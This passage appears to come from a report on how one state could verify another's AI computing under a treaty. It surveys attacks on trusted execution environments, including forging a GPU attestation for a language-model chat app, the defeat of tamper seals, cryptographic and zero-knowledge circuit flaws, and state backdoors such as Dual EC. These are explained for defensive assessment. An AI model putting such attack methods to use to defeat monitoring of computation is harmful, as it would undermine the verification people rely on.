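Most AI computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which the attacks above did not open or probe. Nvidia's GPUs can sign their own attestations, but in Nvidia's Confidential Computing they work with a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor (CPU). SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that Nvidia's scheme uses this virtual machine as its trust anchor.

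The remote party relies on the virtual machine to report correctly which GPU it is using. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's attestation, they could replace the virtual machine with a program that presented a valid attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were local. They tried this on two applications, one of which let users chat with a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

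A register of individual GPUs would stop B from using one GPU's evidence for hundreds of others, but it would not protect the monitoring program. If that program runs on the CPU, B could replace it with one that reports whatever B wants, even if every GPU in the hall is genuine and registered. A would need the GPU itself to produce and sign the count of operations, and would then have to assess how well the GPU resists tampering by an owner with a laboratory.

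### Whether the attacks count

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but they say the attacks fall outside the protection they promised. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it would not enter the weakness in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Neither company could easily fix the chips it has already sold, because the encryption is built into the hardware.

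Researchers reply that customers use these chips as though they had been promised more protection. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. One of these networks, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit from seeing other people's trades in advance, without being detected. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

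Intel did disclose the limits, which have been in its technical papers since 2021. But the researchers have the better argument about what buyers were led to expect, because vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the company that runs the machine, and that company's technicians can open the case.

State A does not have to settle the dispute, because Intel has in effect told it not to rely on the chip alone in B's building. Intel advises anyone relying on its chips to understand the physical protection around them, and its 2026 paper rates freshness protection against physical attack as "No" in both modes.

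### Devices built for hostile owners

Other manufacturers assume from the start that the attacker will have the device. A game console has to stop its owner from running copied games, and a payment card has to keep its keys from a thief who can take it apart. The histories of these devices are a better guide to what designers can achieve when they plan for such an attacker.

| Device | On sale from | Time until a serious break | What failed |
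|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | About six months | A secret key travelled between two chips, where an owner could read it |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | About 15 months, then nearly six years | First a software flaw, which Microsoft repaired; later an electrical disturbance that upset a security check |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | About a year | A mistake in start-up code that nobody could change after manufacture |
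| Xbox One | 2013 | More than 12 years | A precisely timed change in voltage during start-up |

The original Xbox failed in much the same way as the server TEEs did more than two decades later. Andrew Huang, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the attack in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002). Microsoft had relied on the connection between the chips being too fast for an amateur to tap, but Huang tapped it with a cheap homemade board. In the Xbox 360, Microsoft encrypted the memory and protected the integrity of its most sensitive part.

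The Xbox One shows that a determined designer can make a cheap consumer product that resists attacks by its owners for a long time. Microsoft kept the important secrets inside the main chip and treated everything outside it as hostile. Markus Gaasedelen finally broke the start-up process in 2026. But hobbyists had less reason to attack the console, because it had a legitimate mode for running home-made programs. A console maker also succeeds if an attack costs more than the games are worth, whereas B might gain a military advantage from a successful attack.

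Smartcard chips go further, with sensors and a fine mesh of wires over the circuits. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who had worked in pay-television security, showed that he could get past the mesh on an Infineon security chip and read its internal traffic, which took him about six months. Thomas Roche's *EUCLEAK* (2024) found a different weakness in Infineon chips, where the time taken by one step of a calculation revealed the signing key. He needed brief possession of the device and about $11,000 of equipment. The flaw went undetected for 14 years and through some 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels, so a chip with a long clean record and an official certificate can still be open to a usable attack.

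Banks protect their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, small computers in tamper-responding enclosures. A mesh surrounds the circuits, and a battery keeps sensors running even when the module is unplugged. If someone drills, cuts or freezes it, the module erases its keys. IBM's 4758, from the late 1990s, was the first to earn the top grade under the US government's standard. No published attack is known to have defeated its enclosure. But in 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge exploited a weakness in the software to obtain keys from a 4758, sending it a sequence of permitted commands and running a search on about $1,000 of hardware. IBM then issued a fix.

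Weaker enclosures have fared worse. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two widely used, certified card-payment terminals. Both had tamper sensors, which the researchers bypassed with tools as simple as a needle and a paper clip.

An enclosure like IBM's would be the natural model for a treaty, but an AI server is much harder to wrap. A security module draws a few tens of watts, while a server with eight AI chips draws several thousand and needs a constant flow of cooling air or liquid. Technicians also have to replace failed parts, and each authorised opening would erase the keys and require A to register the machine again. A small sealed module beside the AI chips would avoid these difficulties, but A would have to make sure that B could not route work around it.

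### Seals that should show tampering

A Verifier might settle for detecting B's entry rather than preventing it. One way to do this is with a tamper-indicating seal, a tag, loop or electronic device that should show visible or recorded damage after someone opens a container. Inspectors have used seals for decades on nuclear material and on their own equipment.

Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of seal, some commercial and some designed by the US government, for *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (1997). They studied each seal, worked out an attack and practised it. An attack counted as a success only if they got past the seal and left it, or a replacement, in a state that the usual inspection would accept. They defeated all 94 quickly and inexpensively.

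Johnston's team later moved to Argonne National Laboratory, and its tally grew to 244 kinds of seal. One practised person needed 1.4 minutes on average to defeat a seal, with a median of 43 seconds. Devising a successful attack took a median of 12 minutes, and the tools cost a median of about $5. At the average speed, one person could defeat a seal on each of B's 1,250 servers in about 29 hours.

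These results overstate the problem in one respect, because the testers measured themselves against ordinary inspection practice. Johnston argued that inspectors could catch many of the attacks if they knew what to look for and spent a little longer on each seal. The testers also had spare seals and time to rehearse, but so would B, and the tests covered only what one small team could do with cheap tools.

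Johnston also questioned the basic design of ordinary seals, which record evidence when someone opens them, because an intruder can erase the evidence or fit a fresh seal. He proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from the start and destroy it when opened. An intruder who never knew the secret cannot put it back. A tamper-responding enclosure works on the same principle, and its keys could serve as the secret.

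### The choices open to A

Tamper resistance is attractive because A would not have to visit the device. The records above suggest that A could hope for years of protection from a chip designed to resist its owner, but could not tell in advance whether the protection would last 12 years or six months. A should not expect today's server TEEs to withstand physical attack for even six months.

Tamper evidence places fewer demands on the hardware but requires inspection visits. A would have to supply the seals, keep their secrets from B, and examine them closely. A would learn of tampering only at the next visit, unless the seals could send a signal.

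Chip makers already assume that their chips are kept on guarded premises. *TEE Anchor* notes that an interposer attack is impossible for someone who cannot reach the machine, so a closely guarded data centre resists it better. But the guards at B's data centre work for B, so A would gain this protection only if staff from A or a third country shared control of the doors, or if B put the chips in a neutral country. B would then have to accept foreigners beside its most valuable machines.

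A could also take servers away at random and examine them in a laboratory. To complete a forbidden run over a whole year, B would need about 800 of its 10,000 chips, or 100 of its 1,250 servers. If B tampered with those 100, or 8 percent, and A drew 28 servers in the course of the year, the chance of finding at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.08)^{28}\approx 0.90.$$

That is roughly one server every 13 days. If B used the whole hall and finished in 29 days, any server A drew during the run would carry the evidence. Spreading the run over several years would not help B much either, because A would keep drawing servers.

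The calculation assumes that the laboratory always recognises tampering. If it caught tampering only half the time, A would need 57 servers for the same result. The calculation also assumes that B cannot remove the evidence first. B could probably take out an interposer about as quickly as it put it in, so a day's notice would ruin the method. Inspectors would have to be in the hall already, choose a server by a method that B could not predict, and take custody of it before anyone touched it. They would need to take the whole server, because an interposer sits beside the processor and the chip alone might look untouched.

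## Testing deployed cryptography for flaws in code and keys

Every mechanism described so far relies on cryptography. A chip signs its attestations, a hash identifies the monitoring program, and a zero-knowledge proof is almost entirely cryptography. Deployed cryptography has four layers, and a serious fault in any of them can defeat the whole system.

- The mathematical problem is a task that nobody knows how to do quickly, such as finding the two prime numbers that somebody multiplied to get a very large number.
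- The protocol is the recipe that turns such a problem into something useful, such as a signature or a proof.
- The code carries out the protocol on a real computer.
- The keys are the secret numbers that the rest depends on. This layer includes how a device generates them, where it stores them and who can reach them.

Most known failures in deployed cryptography occurred in layers other than the mathematical problem, which gets most of the attention when people ask whether cryptography is safe.

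### Where researchers found the flaws

In *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined 269 cryptographic flaws recorded between January 2011 and May 2014 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public list of software flaws. Only 17 percent were in cryptographic libraries, the shared packages of code that specialists write for other programmers. The other 83 percent were in applications that used the libraries wrongly or not at all.

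Many of the mistakes were basic. In 79 cases an application sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it. In 42 it did not properly check a server's certificate, and in 26 a programmer had written the secret key into the program. The mathematics did matter in another 37 cases, which involved weak or obsolete ciphers, but the developers had not switched to the better ones available.

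Flaws in libraries are rarer, but each affects many applications. In one of Apple's libraries, a duplicated line of code made phones and computers skip a certificate check for over a year. GnuTLS, a library that hundreds of software packages depend on, had a similar fault for more than ten years.

In *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), Blessing, Specter and Weitzner counted every kind of flaw in libraries alone. They attributed 27.5 percent of the flaws to the design or implementation of the cryptography and a further 19.4 percent to side channels. In libraries written in C and C++, memory-handling errors caused or worsened 48.4 percent of the flaws. An earlier version, *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), covered 312 flaws in eight libraries and attributed 27.2 percent to cryptographic faults and 37.2 percent to memory errors. The later memory figure includes flaws that such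 errors only made worse, which may explain part of the increase.

In the 2021 version, these flaws lasted a median of 4.18 years from the release of the flawed library to the release of its repair. Many users remain exposed for longer because they install repairs late. State A's claim has to hold for five years, so a flaw could be present for most of that time before anybody fixed it. Specialists also continue to make cryptographic mistakes. Until May 2026, wolfSSL, one of the eight libraries, reused numbers that must never repeat when it encrypted with the ARIA-GCM cipher, according to Anthropic's *ARIA-GCM Nonce Reuse in TLS 1.2 Record Encryption in wolfSSL* (2026).

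### When the mathematics failed

The best-known exception is MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced pairs of different inputs with the same MD5 hash. Four years later, another team used the weakness to create a certificate that could have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012 investigators found that Flame, an espionage program, had exploited MD5 to appear to be genuine Microsoft software. By then the weakness had been public for eight years, so Microsoft's slowness in retiring MD5 was also to blame.

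More recent breaks involved candidates for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited designs and asked cryptographers to attack them. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a key for Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for exchanging keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE required users to publish extra data, which the attack used to recover the secret key. No one has yet found an efficient way to solve the more general mathematical problem behind SIKE.

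Neither design had become a standard, so the competition worked as intended. But both had survived years of expert review before they were broken within hours or days. It is better to rely on mathematical problems with a long history of failed attacks, and to be wary of a proof system that needs a new one.

### A generator with too few outcomes

In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, changed the code of the OpenSSL library. Lazar and colleagues write that he wanted to silence warnings from a tool that looks for memory errors. OpenSSL makes keys from a pool of unpredictable data, and his change stopped it from adding that data to the pool. Almost the only thing that still varied was the number the operating system gives to each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values.

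Debian could therefore produce only about 32,768 different keys of each type and size on a given kind of computer. An attacker could generate them all in advance and look up the one that matched a victim's public key. The flaw spread to systems based on Debian, such as Ubuntu, and lasted about 20 months until Luciano Bello discovered it in 2008.

The mathematics and the protocol were sound. Each key also looked normal on its own, because the flaw was that too few different keys were possible. If B's chips drew their attestation keys from such a small set, B could forge signatures without opening a chip.

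### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL's implementation of the web protocol TLS. TLS has an optional "heartbeat" feature that checks whether a connection is still alive. One computer sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If someone sent a few letters and claimed to have sent thousands, the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time. That could include passwords and sometimes the server's private key.

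The faulty version came out in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014. Blessing and colleagues state that up to 66 percent of all websites were vulnerable, which is probably too high. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular sites with secure connections had been exposed. Ordinary server logs did not record the attack, so operators could not rule out that someone had copied their keys and had to replace their certificates as well as the software.

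Lazar and colleagues did not count Heartbleed among their 269 flaws because its cause, a missing length check, is not a cryptographic error. A treaty evaluator who asked only about the cryptography would have missed it too. Most websites did not need the heartbeat feature, which is similar in that respect to live migration in Intel's TDX. Blessing and colleagues found that at least one vulnerability entered OpenSSL for every thousand lines of code added, which is a good reason for A to ask for the smallest program that can do the job.

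### RSA keys that share a prime

RSA is one of the oldest and most common systems for signatures and encryption. Its public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Nobody has published a practical way to find the primes of a large, well-made key. But if two keys share a prime, anyone who has both public keys can find that prime with Euclid's algorithm for computing common factors.

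Take two tiny public keys, 11413 and 12827. Dividing the larger by the smaller leaves 1414. Dividing 11413 by 1414 leaves 101, and 101 divides 1414 exactly. So 101 is a factor of both keys:

$$11413 = 101\times 113,\qquad 12827 = 101\times 127.$$

The attacker recovers both private keys at once without solving the hard problem. The method is fast even when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

Two properly generated keys would practically never share a prime, because there are so many primes to choose from. In 2012, for *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues collected millions of public keys from internet servers and checked them against one another for shared primes. The shared primes let them compute the private keys of about 64,000 TLS servers, or 0.5 percent of those they scanned. A team led by Arjen Lenstra independently found the same problem that year.

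Most of the weak keys belonged to routers, firewalls and similar devices that had generated their keys soon after first being switched on, before they had gathered enough unpredictable data. Two devices of the same model could start from the same state and choose the same first prime, then choose different second primes because their states had diverged slightly by then. A new AI chip that generates its attestation key on the production line could have a similar problem unless it has a good hardware source of random numbers.

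In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues found a subtler fault, known as ROCA, in a library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated primes fast enough for a small chip but left a hidden structure in every prime. They estimated that an attacker could use this structure to factor a 1,024-bit key for under $100 of rented computing time and a 2,048-bit key for about $20,000 to $40,000. The chips were in computers and national identity cards, including Estonia's, which later needed new certificates. The chips had passed formal certification, as had the Infineon chips in which Thomas Roche later found EUCLEAK.

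ROCA keys were all different and did not share primes, so the 2012 comparison would not have exposed them. Software can now recognise an affected public key in less than a millisecond because researchers know the pattern, but such a test helps A only with faults that somebody has already discovered.

### How a false statement gets a valid proof

Zero-knowledge systems have the same four layers, but their code also includes a circuit, a set of equations, or constraints, that programmers write to express the statement to be proved. If they leave out a constraint, a dishonest prover can satisfy the rest with false numbers.

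Suppose the treaty limit is 10 units of computation, and B has to prove that its total, *x*, is no larger. One way is for B to supply its unused allowance, *d*, as a secret number and for the circuit to check that *x* + *d* = 10. If B used 7 units, then *d* is 3. Proof systems, however, calculate with a limited set of numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If the set has 97 numbers and B used 15 units, B can supply *d* = 92:

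$$15+92=107\equiv 10 \pmod{97}.$$

The equation holds, so B gets a valid proof that 15 is within a limit of 10. The programmer should have constrained *d* to lie between 0 and 10. Tests with honest data would never expose the mistake, because honest software always supplies the right *d*.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar real case. OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, split certain numbers into two parts but did not limit the upper part to the range from 0 to 15. A prover could therefore replace 4,095, which is 255 + 15 × 256, with 8,191, which is 255 + 31 × 256.

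### Counterfeit money that nobody could see

The most serious known example was in Zcash, a digital currency that hides who pays whom and how much. Each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that the payer owns the money and has not already spent it. In May 2022, Zcash introduced a pool of hidden money called Orchard. On 29 May 2026, Taylor Hornby, with the help of an AI system, found a flaw in Orchard's circuit.

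At one step, the circuit was supposed to multiply a particular value, but according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the code used a command that fills in a number without constraining it. Other constraints kept the number the same throughout the calculation, but none required it to be the correct one. A dishonest payer could choose it freely and spend the same money many times, and each payment would look new and legitimate. The repair replaced that command with one that copies the correct value and adds the missing constraint.

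Hornby wrote a working attack and tested it on a private copy of the network. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, who discovered the flaw, write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) that cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone had used it before, because the proofs hide the evidence. They think earlier use is unlikely, partly because leading cryptographers had studied the system for years without noticing the problem. This argument offers little comfort to A, because those years of expert study would have been A's main reason for trusting the circuit, and a state could employ cryptographers as good as the ones who missed the flaw.

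Zcash had one protection that did not depend on the circuit. Its "turnstile" keeps a public count of the money entering and leaving each pool and does not let more come out than went in. An attacker could have created counterfeit money inside Orchard but could not have increased the total supply. A could look for a similar check that does not depend on B's proofs, such as measuring the data centre's electricity use and comparing it with the computation the proofs cover.

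Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) quotes Josh Swihart, whose company led the repair, as saying the bug was "a flaw in the handwritten rules, not in the underlying cryptography". An earlier Zcash flaw was instead an error in the published protocol on which Zcash had relied since 2016, according to Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed the currency. The protocol begins with a setup that produces public numbers for everyone to use. The published instructions mistakenly produced some extra numbers, and anyone who had them could turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

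The scheme had no security proof of its own and relied on the proof for a similar scheme. When the company's cryptographers tried to write a proof for it, they did not notice the error. One of them, Ariel Gabizon, found it in March 2018. The company deleted the public file containing the dangerous numbers, pretended this was an accident, and hid the repair in a planned upgrade eight months later. Secrecy probably protected the users, but it would be awkward in a treaty, because if the developers were in state B, state A might be the last to learn that its proofs could be forged.

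### Challenges the prover can predict

In sumcheck, a Verifier sends each random question, which is inconvenient when thousands of people need to check the same proof. Most systems therefore use the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover hashes everything it has committed to so far and uses the result as the next question. The prover cannot control the output of a good hash function, so the question is as hard to predict as a random one.

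This works only if the hash covers everything the prover could change. In 2022 Trail of Bits, a security company, announced that several proof libraries had left some of these values out of the hash, and named the flaw Frozen Heart. A dishonest prover could calculate the question first and then choose the missing value to make a false answer fit. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to incomplete descriptions in the original papers. Several teams working separately from those descriptions made the same mistake.

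Even a correctly implemented proof system may accept a proof of a false result. *How to Prove False Statements* (Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard proof system built on sumcheck. For any hash function the system's designers might choose, an attacker can construct a circuit that does the same job as an ordinary one but allows a false result to be proved. The attacker has to design the circuit, so A should never accept one that B alone has written.

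State A could avoid both problems by sending the random questions itself. A would have to stay in contact while B produced the proof, which seems reasonable for a treaty. But the proof would convince only A, because other states could suspect that A had told B the questions in advance.

### The wider record of proof systems

Chaliasos and colleagues collected reports of 141 flaws in systems that use SNARKs, a common family of short zero-knowledge proofs. The reports date from 2018 to 2024, and most come from security audits.

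| Part of the system | Flaws | Flaws that let a false statement pass |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 |
| Code that produces and checks proofs | 23 | 17 |
| The application around the proof | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler that turns the programmer's text into equations | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

In 95 of the 99 circuit flaws, constraints were missing or too weak. Only 3 of the 141 flaws leaked secrets, so a failure in a SNARK is much more likely to hurt the verifier than the prover.

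The most common cause, in 34 cases, was incorrectly translating ordinary program logic into equations. Programmers have to rebuild some of this logic by hand, including fixed-point arithmetic, a way of handling fractions. Neural networks use fractions constantly, so their circuits would offer many chances for such mistakes.

The counts need some caution because auditors found many of these flaws before anyone could exploit them, and many reports did not include a working attack. In 2024 Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK, but they pointed out that the privacy of the proofs can make attacks hard to detect.

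Developers now try to avoid handwritten circuits by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Experts write the circuit once, and everybody else can reuse it. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six of these machines and found 11 bugs in three of them. One bug, in a product that auditors had already examined, earned a $50,000 reward. Wen and colleagues then tested six leading machines with a better tool and found 14 more bugs, which the developers have since repaired.

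The better tool alters the prover's secret numbers at awkward points, such as division by zero, and checks whether the circuit still accepts them. Wen and colleagues tried it on 37 known bugs, and it detected 25, compared with 5 for the earlier tool. Because it missed 12, a machine that passes the newer test could still have serious flaws.

The tools used to write and compile circuits and programs can also introduce errors. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs in four sets of tools for writing circuits, and seven of the bugs could cause a false statement to be accepted. In some cases the tool dropped constraints that the programmer had written correctly. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that a zkVM's proof applies to the compiled program, which may differ from the source code that people read and approved. If the compiler has a bug, B could honestly produce a proof for the wrong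 program.

### Proving that the code is correct

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that code meets a written specification. The proof covers every case in the specification, not just the ones somebody tests. In 2014, Lazar and colleagues reported that the usual tools could handle cryptographic routines only for inputs of a fixed size.

Formally verified cryptography now runs on a vast number of ordinary computers. Mozilla's Firefox browser has used routines from HACL*, a verified library, since 2017. Google's BoringSSL, the library inside the Chrome browser, includes verified arithmetic code from Fiat Cryptography, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the proofs cover only selected routines, and most of the code around them has no such proof.

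A proof that covered OpenSSL's message handling would have ruled out Heartbleed, and one that required every key to depend on all the gathered random data would have exposed the Debian change. But formal verification would not have protected the routers in the 2012 scan, because their code could be correct and still have no unpredictable data from which to generate keys.

Testing methods are less mature for zero-knowledge circuits. Wen and colleagues say that Picus, a tool that can prove a circuit has no missing constraints, can handle thousands of constraints. A production zkVM has hundreds of thousands of equations. Auditors have also been slow to use the specialised tools available, which appeared in only 5 of the 75 relevant audits that Chaliasos and colleagues reviewed. After the Orchard flaw, Wilcox and colleagues announced a project to formally verify the circuit, which had been in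 use for four years.

### Checks to demand before relying on a system

A should ask for a formal proof of the code that checks B's proofs. This code is much smaller than the code that produces B's proofs, and A relies on it directly. The circuit matters just as much but is harder to verify, so A may have to accept a formal proof of its most delicate parts and a long audit of the rest. The audit would need to be longer than zkSecurity's (2026) review of Orchard after the flaw, which had two consultants and one week. Whoever does the work should also compare the circuit's specification with the treaty's wording.

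Independent implementations protect against mistakes that only one team made. A could require two proofs from different systems and accept B's claim only if both pass. Some blockchain projects are already experimenting with this. A second proof would add to the computation required, which is already far too much for a large training run, and a disagreement would halt the process until somebody worked out which system was wrong. Separate teams can also copy the same error from one paper, as happened with Frozen Heart, so the second system should use a different protocol as well as different code.

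Some proof systems need public parameters from a setup that also creates a secret, and anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. A should prefer a system without such a setup. Otherwise, A could insist on taking part in a joint ceremony designed so that nobody can reconstruct the secret as long as one participant destroys its share. A would then have to trust only itself to destroy a share. A should also ask for a public explanation of how the designers chose the remaining parameters, because a government could pick them to create a weakness.

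Tests of key generation are the cheapest check on the list. A will hold a register of 10,000 public keys and can compare them all for duplicates, shared primes and the ROCA pattern. Even a small sample can reveal a generator as bad as Debian's. If each of 32,768 keys is equally likely, the chance of at least one duplicate among 250 chips is about

$$1-e^{-\frac{250\times 249}{2\times 32768}}\approx 0.61,$$

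and the full register would contain roughly 1,500 matching pairs. These tests can be done from A's own offices, but they detect only gross faults and patterns that researchers already know. To look for an unknown pattern, A would need the design of the random number generator and some chips to test in its own laboratory, including their behaviour in the first seconds after power-on.

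## Checking cryptography for tampering by states

Most of the flaws described so far were accidents, and some left traces that an outsider could find, such as duplicate keys or shared primes. A backdoor is a deliberate weakness that its author can use and others are not meant to find. The author usually knows which tests people will run and can make sure the product passes them. Under a treaty, state B might plant a backdoor to forge its reports, or state A might plant one in the monitoring equipment to read B's secrets.

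States have tampered with cryptography by controlling companies that sell it, influencing the standards that specify it, altering finished products, and abusing the certificates that computers use to verify identities.

### The supplier: Crypto AG

During the Cold War, many governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes how the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970, each taking half the shares. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

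The purchase grew out of a friendship between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. In the early 1950s, Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read, in return for $700,000. US officials rejected the deal because they did not trust Hagelin. He kept sending them details about his customers, however, and an unwritten agreement followed.

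*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reported that the CIA read the messages of allies and adversaries for decades through cipher machines sold by the Swiss company Crypto AG. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, designed the inner workings of some later electronic models. Their output looked random but repeated itself soon enough for analysts to find the pattern. Most of the company's staff did not know this. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. He had apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines on his own initiative.

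A neutral government may be unable to vouch for a company on its own territory, so A and B may not be safe buying their equipment from a neutral country. Crypto AG's customers thought they were doing that when they bought from the Swiss company. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind it and had benefited from the information, according to parliamentary findings reported by SecurityWeek. The Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019.

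The Soviet Union and China, the United States' main rivals, never bought Crypto AG's machines. The operation worked against states that relied on a foreign supplier, and B would probably be more suspicious than they were.

### The standard: Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a little true randomness into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret internal state, which it updates each time it produces an output. Some outputs become secret keys, and others are sent openly over the network to make each connection unique. Anyone who could work out the state from a public output could predict the keys that follow.

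The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a random number generator that uses points on an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. A computer can do this easily, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

The standard specifies two public points, *P* and *Q*. If the current state is *s*<sub>1</sub>, the generator calculates its output *r*<sub>1</sub> and its next state *s*<sub>2</sub> as

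$$r_1=x(s_1Q),\qquad s_2=x(s_1P),$$

where *x* means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Suppose that whoever chose the points also knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. This person sees *r*<sub>1</sub> and uses the equation of the curve to recover the whole point *s*<sub>1</sub>*Q*. Multiplying that point by *d* gives

$$d(s_1Q)=s_1(dQ)=s_1P.$$

The horizontal coordinate of *s*<sub>1</sub>*P* is the next state, *s*<sub>2</sub>. The attacker never learns *s*<sub>1</sub> but can calculate every later output from *s*<sub>2</sub>. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but the attacker has only 65,536 possibilities to try.

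The same trick works with ordinary numbers that wrap around at 101. Let *Q* be 7 and *d* be 5, so *P* is 35. If the state is 4, the output is 4 × 7 = 28 and the next state is 4 × 35 = 140, which wraps around to 39. An attacker who sees 28 can multiply it by 5, which also gives 140 and so 39. Anyone could find *d* by simple arithmetic here, but that should be infeasible on the real curve. Whoever makes the points, however, can choose *d* first.

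In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace how this generator became a standard. It appeared in a draft from the American National Standards Institute in 2004 and in an international standard in 2005. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in June 2006. The researchers found no public documents from that time that named the NSA as the designer.

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for a random private key. Whoever held that private key could easily calculate *d*. Johnson added that generating *Q* a different way would have made *d* much harder to know, but that the NSA had rejected this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

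NIST added an appendix explaining how users could make their own points, but its rules let it certify only products that used the NSA's points. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed that a backdoor was possible. NIST kept the standard because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. Dual EC stayed in dozens of commercial libraries and was the default in one from RSA Security. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

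In September 2013, newspapers reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST stopped recommending Dual EC that month and formally removed it in 2015 (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015). NIST told Bloomberg that it "no longer had full trust in the base assumptions" behind the algorithm's security (*Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers*, 2021).

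Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency knows *d*. Bernstein and his co-authors, working with other researchers, put points with a known *d* into four software libraries and attacked secure web connections. On a small research cluster, the easiest attack took under three seconds and another took about three hours. These researchers had already done this when Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that he had challenged critics to make their own points and recover real secrets, and that no one had done so.

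A common type of digital signature uses a new secret random number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signing key. If a chip used to verify a treaty generated these numbers with Dual EC, whoever knew *d* might obtain the chip's attestation key without touching the chip, and forge its attestations.

### The product: Juniper's ScreenOS

Juniper Networks sells equipment that protects company and government networks. Its NetScreen devices provided virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between distant offices. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. Juniper told congressional investigators that it did so "at the request of a customer", according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help in cracking Juniper*. Bloomberg's sources identified the customer as the US Department of Defense.

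Juniper claimed it had guarded against the backdoor by using its own *Q* instead of the NSA's and by passing the output through a second generator. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) examined dozens of versions of the software and found that the second safeguard had never worked. Two parts of the program shared a counter. The first left it at its final value, so the loop for the second generator never ran, and devices sent out raw Dual EC output.

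Juniper had also lengthened the random numbers that its devices sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes to recover the generator's internal state, so the old length would have prevented the attack. The researchers could not tell whether these changes were innocent. Juniper has never explained how it made its *Q*.

In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one and changed the expected answer in a built-in test to match. From then on, anyone who knew the new *d* could decrypt VPN traffic, and the old *d*, if anyone had it, no longer worked. Juniper announced the intrusion in December 2015. Its first repair restored the old *Q* but left the underlying weakness in place.

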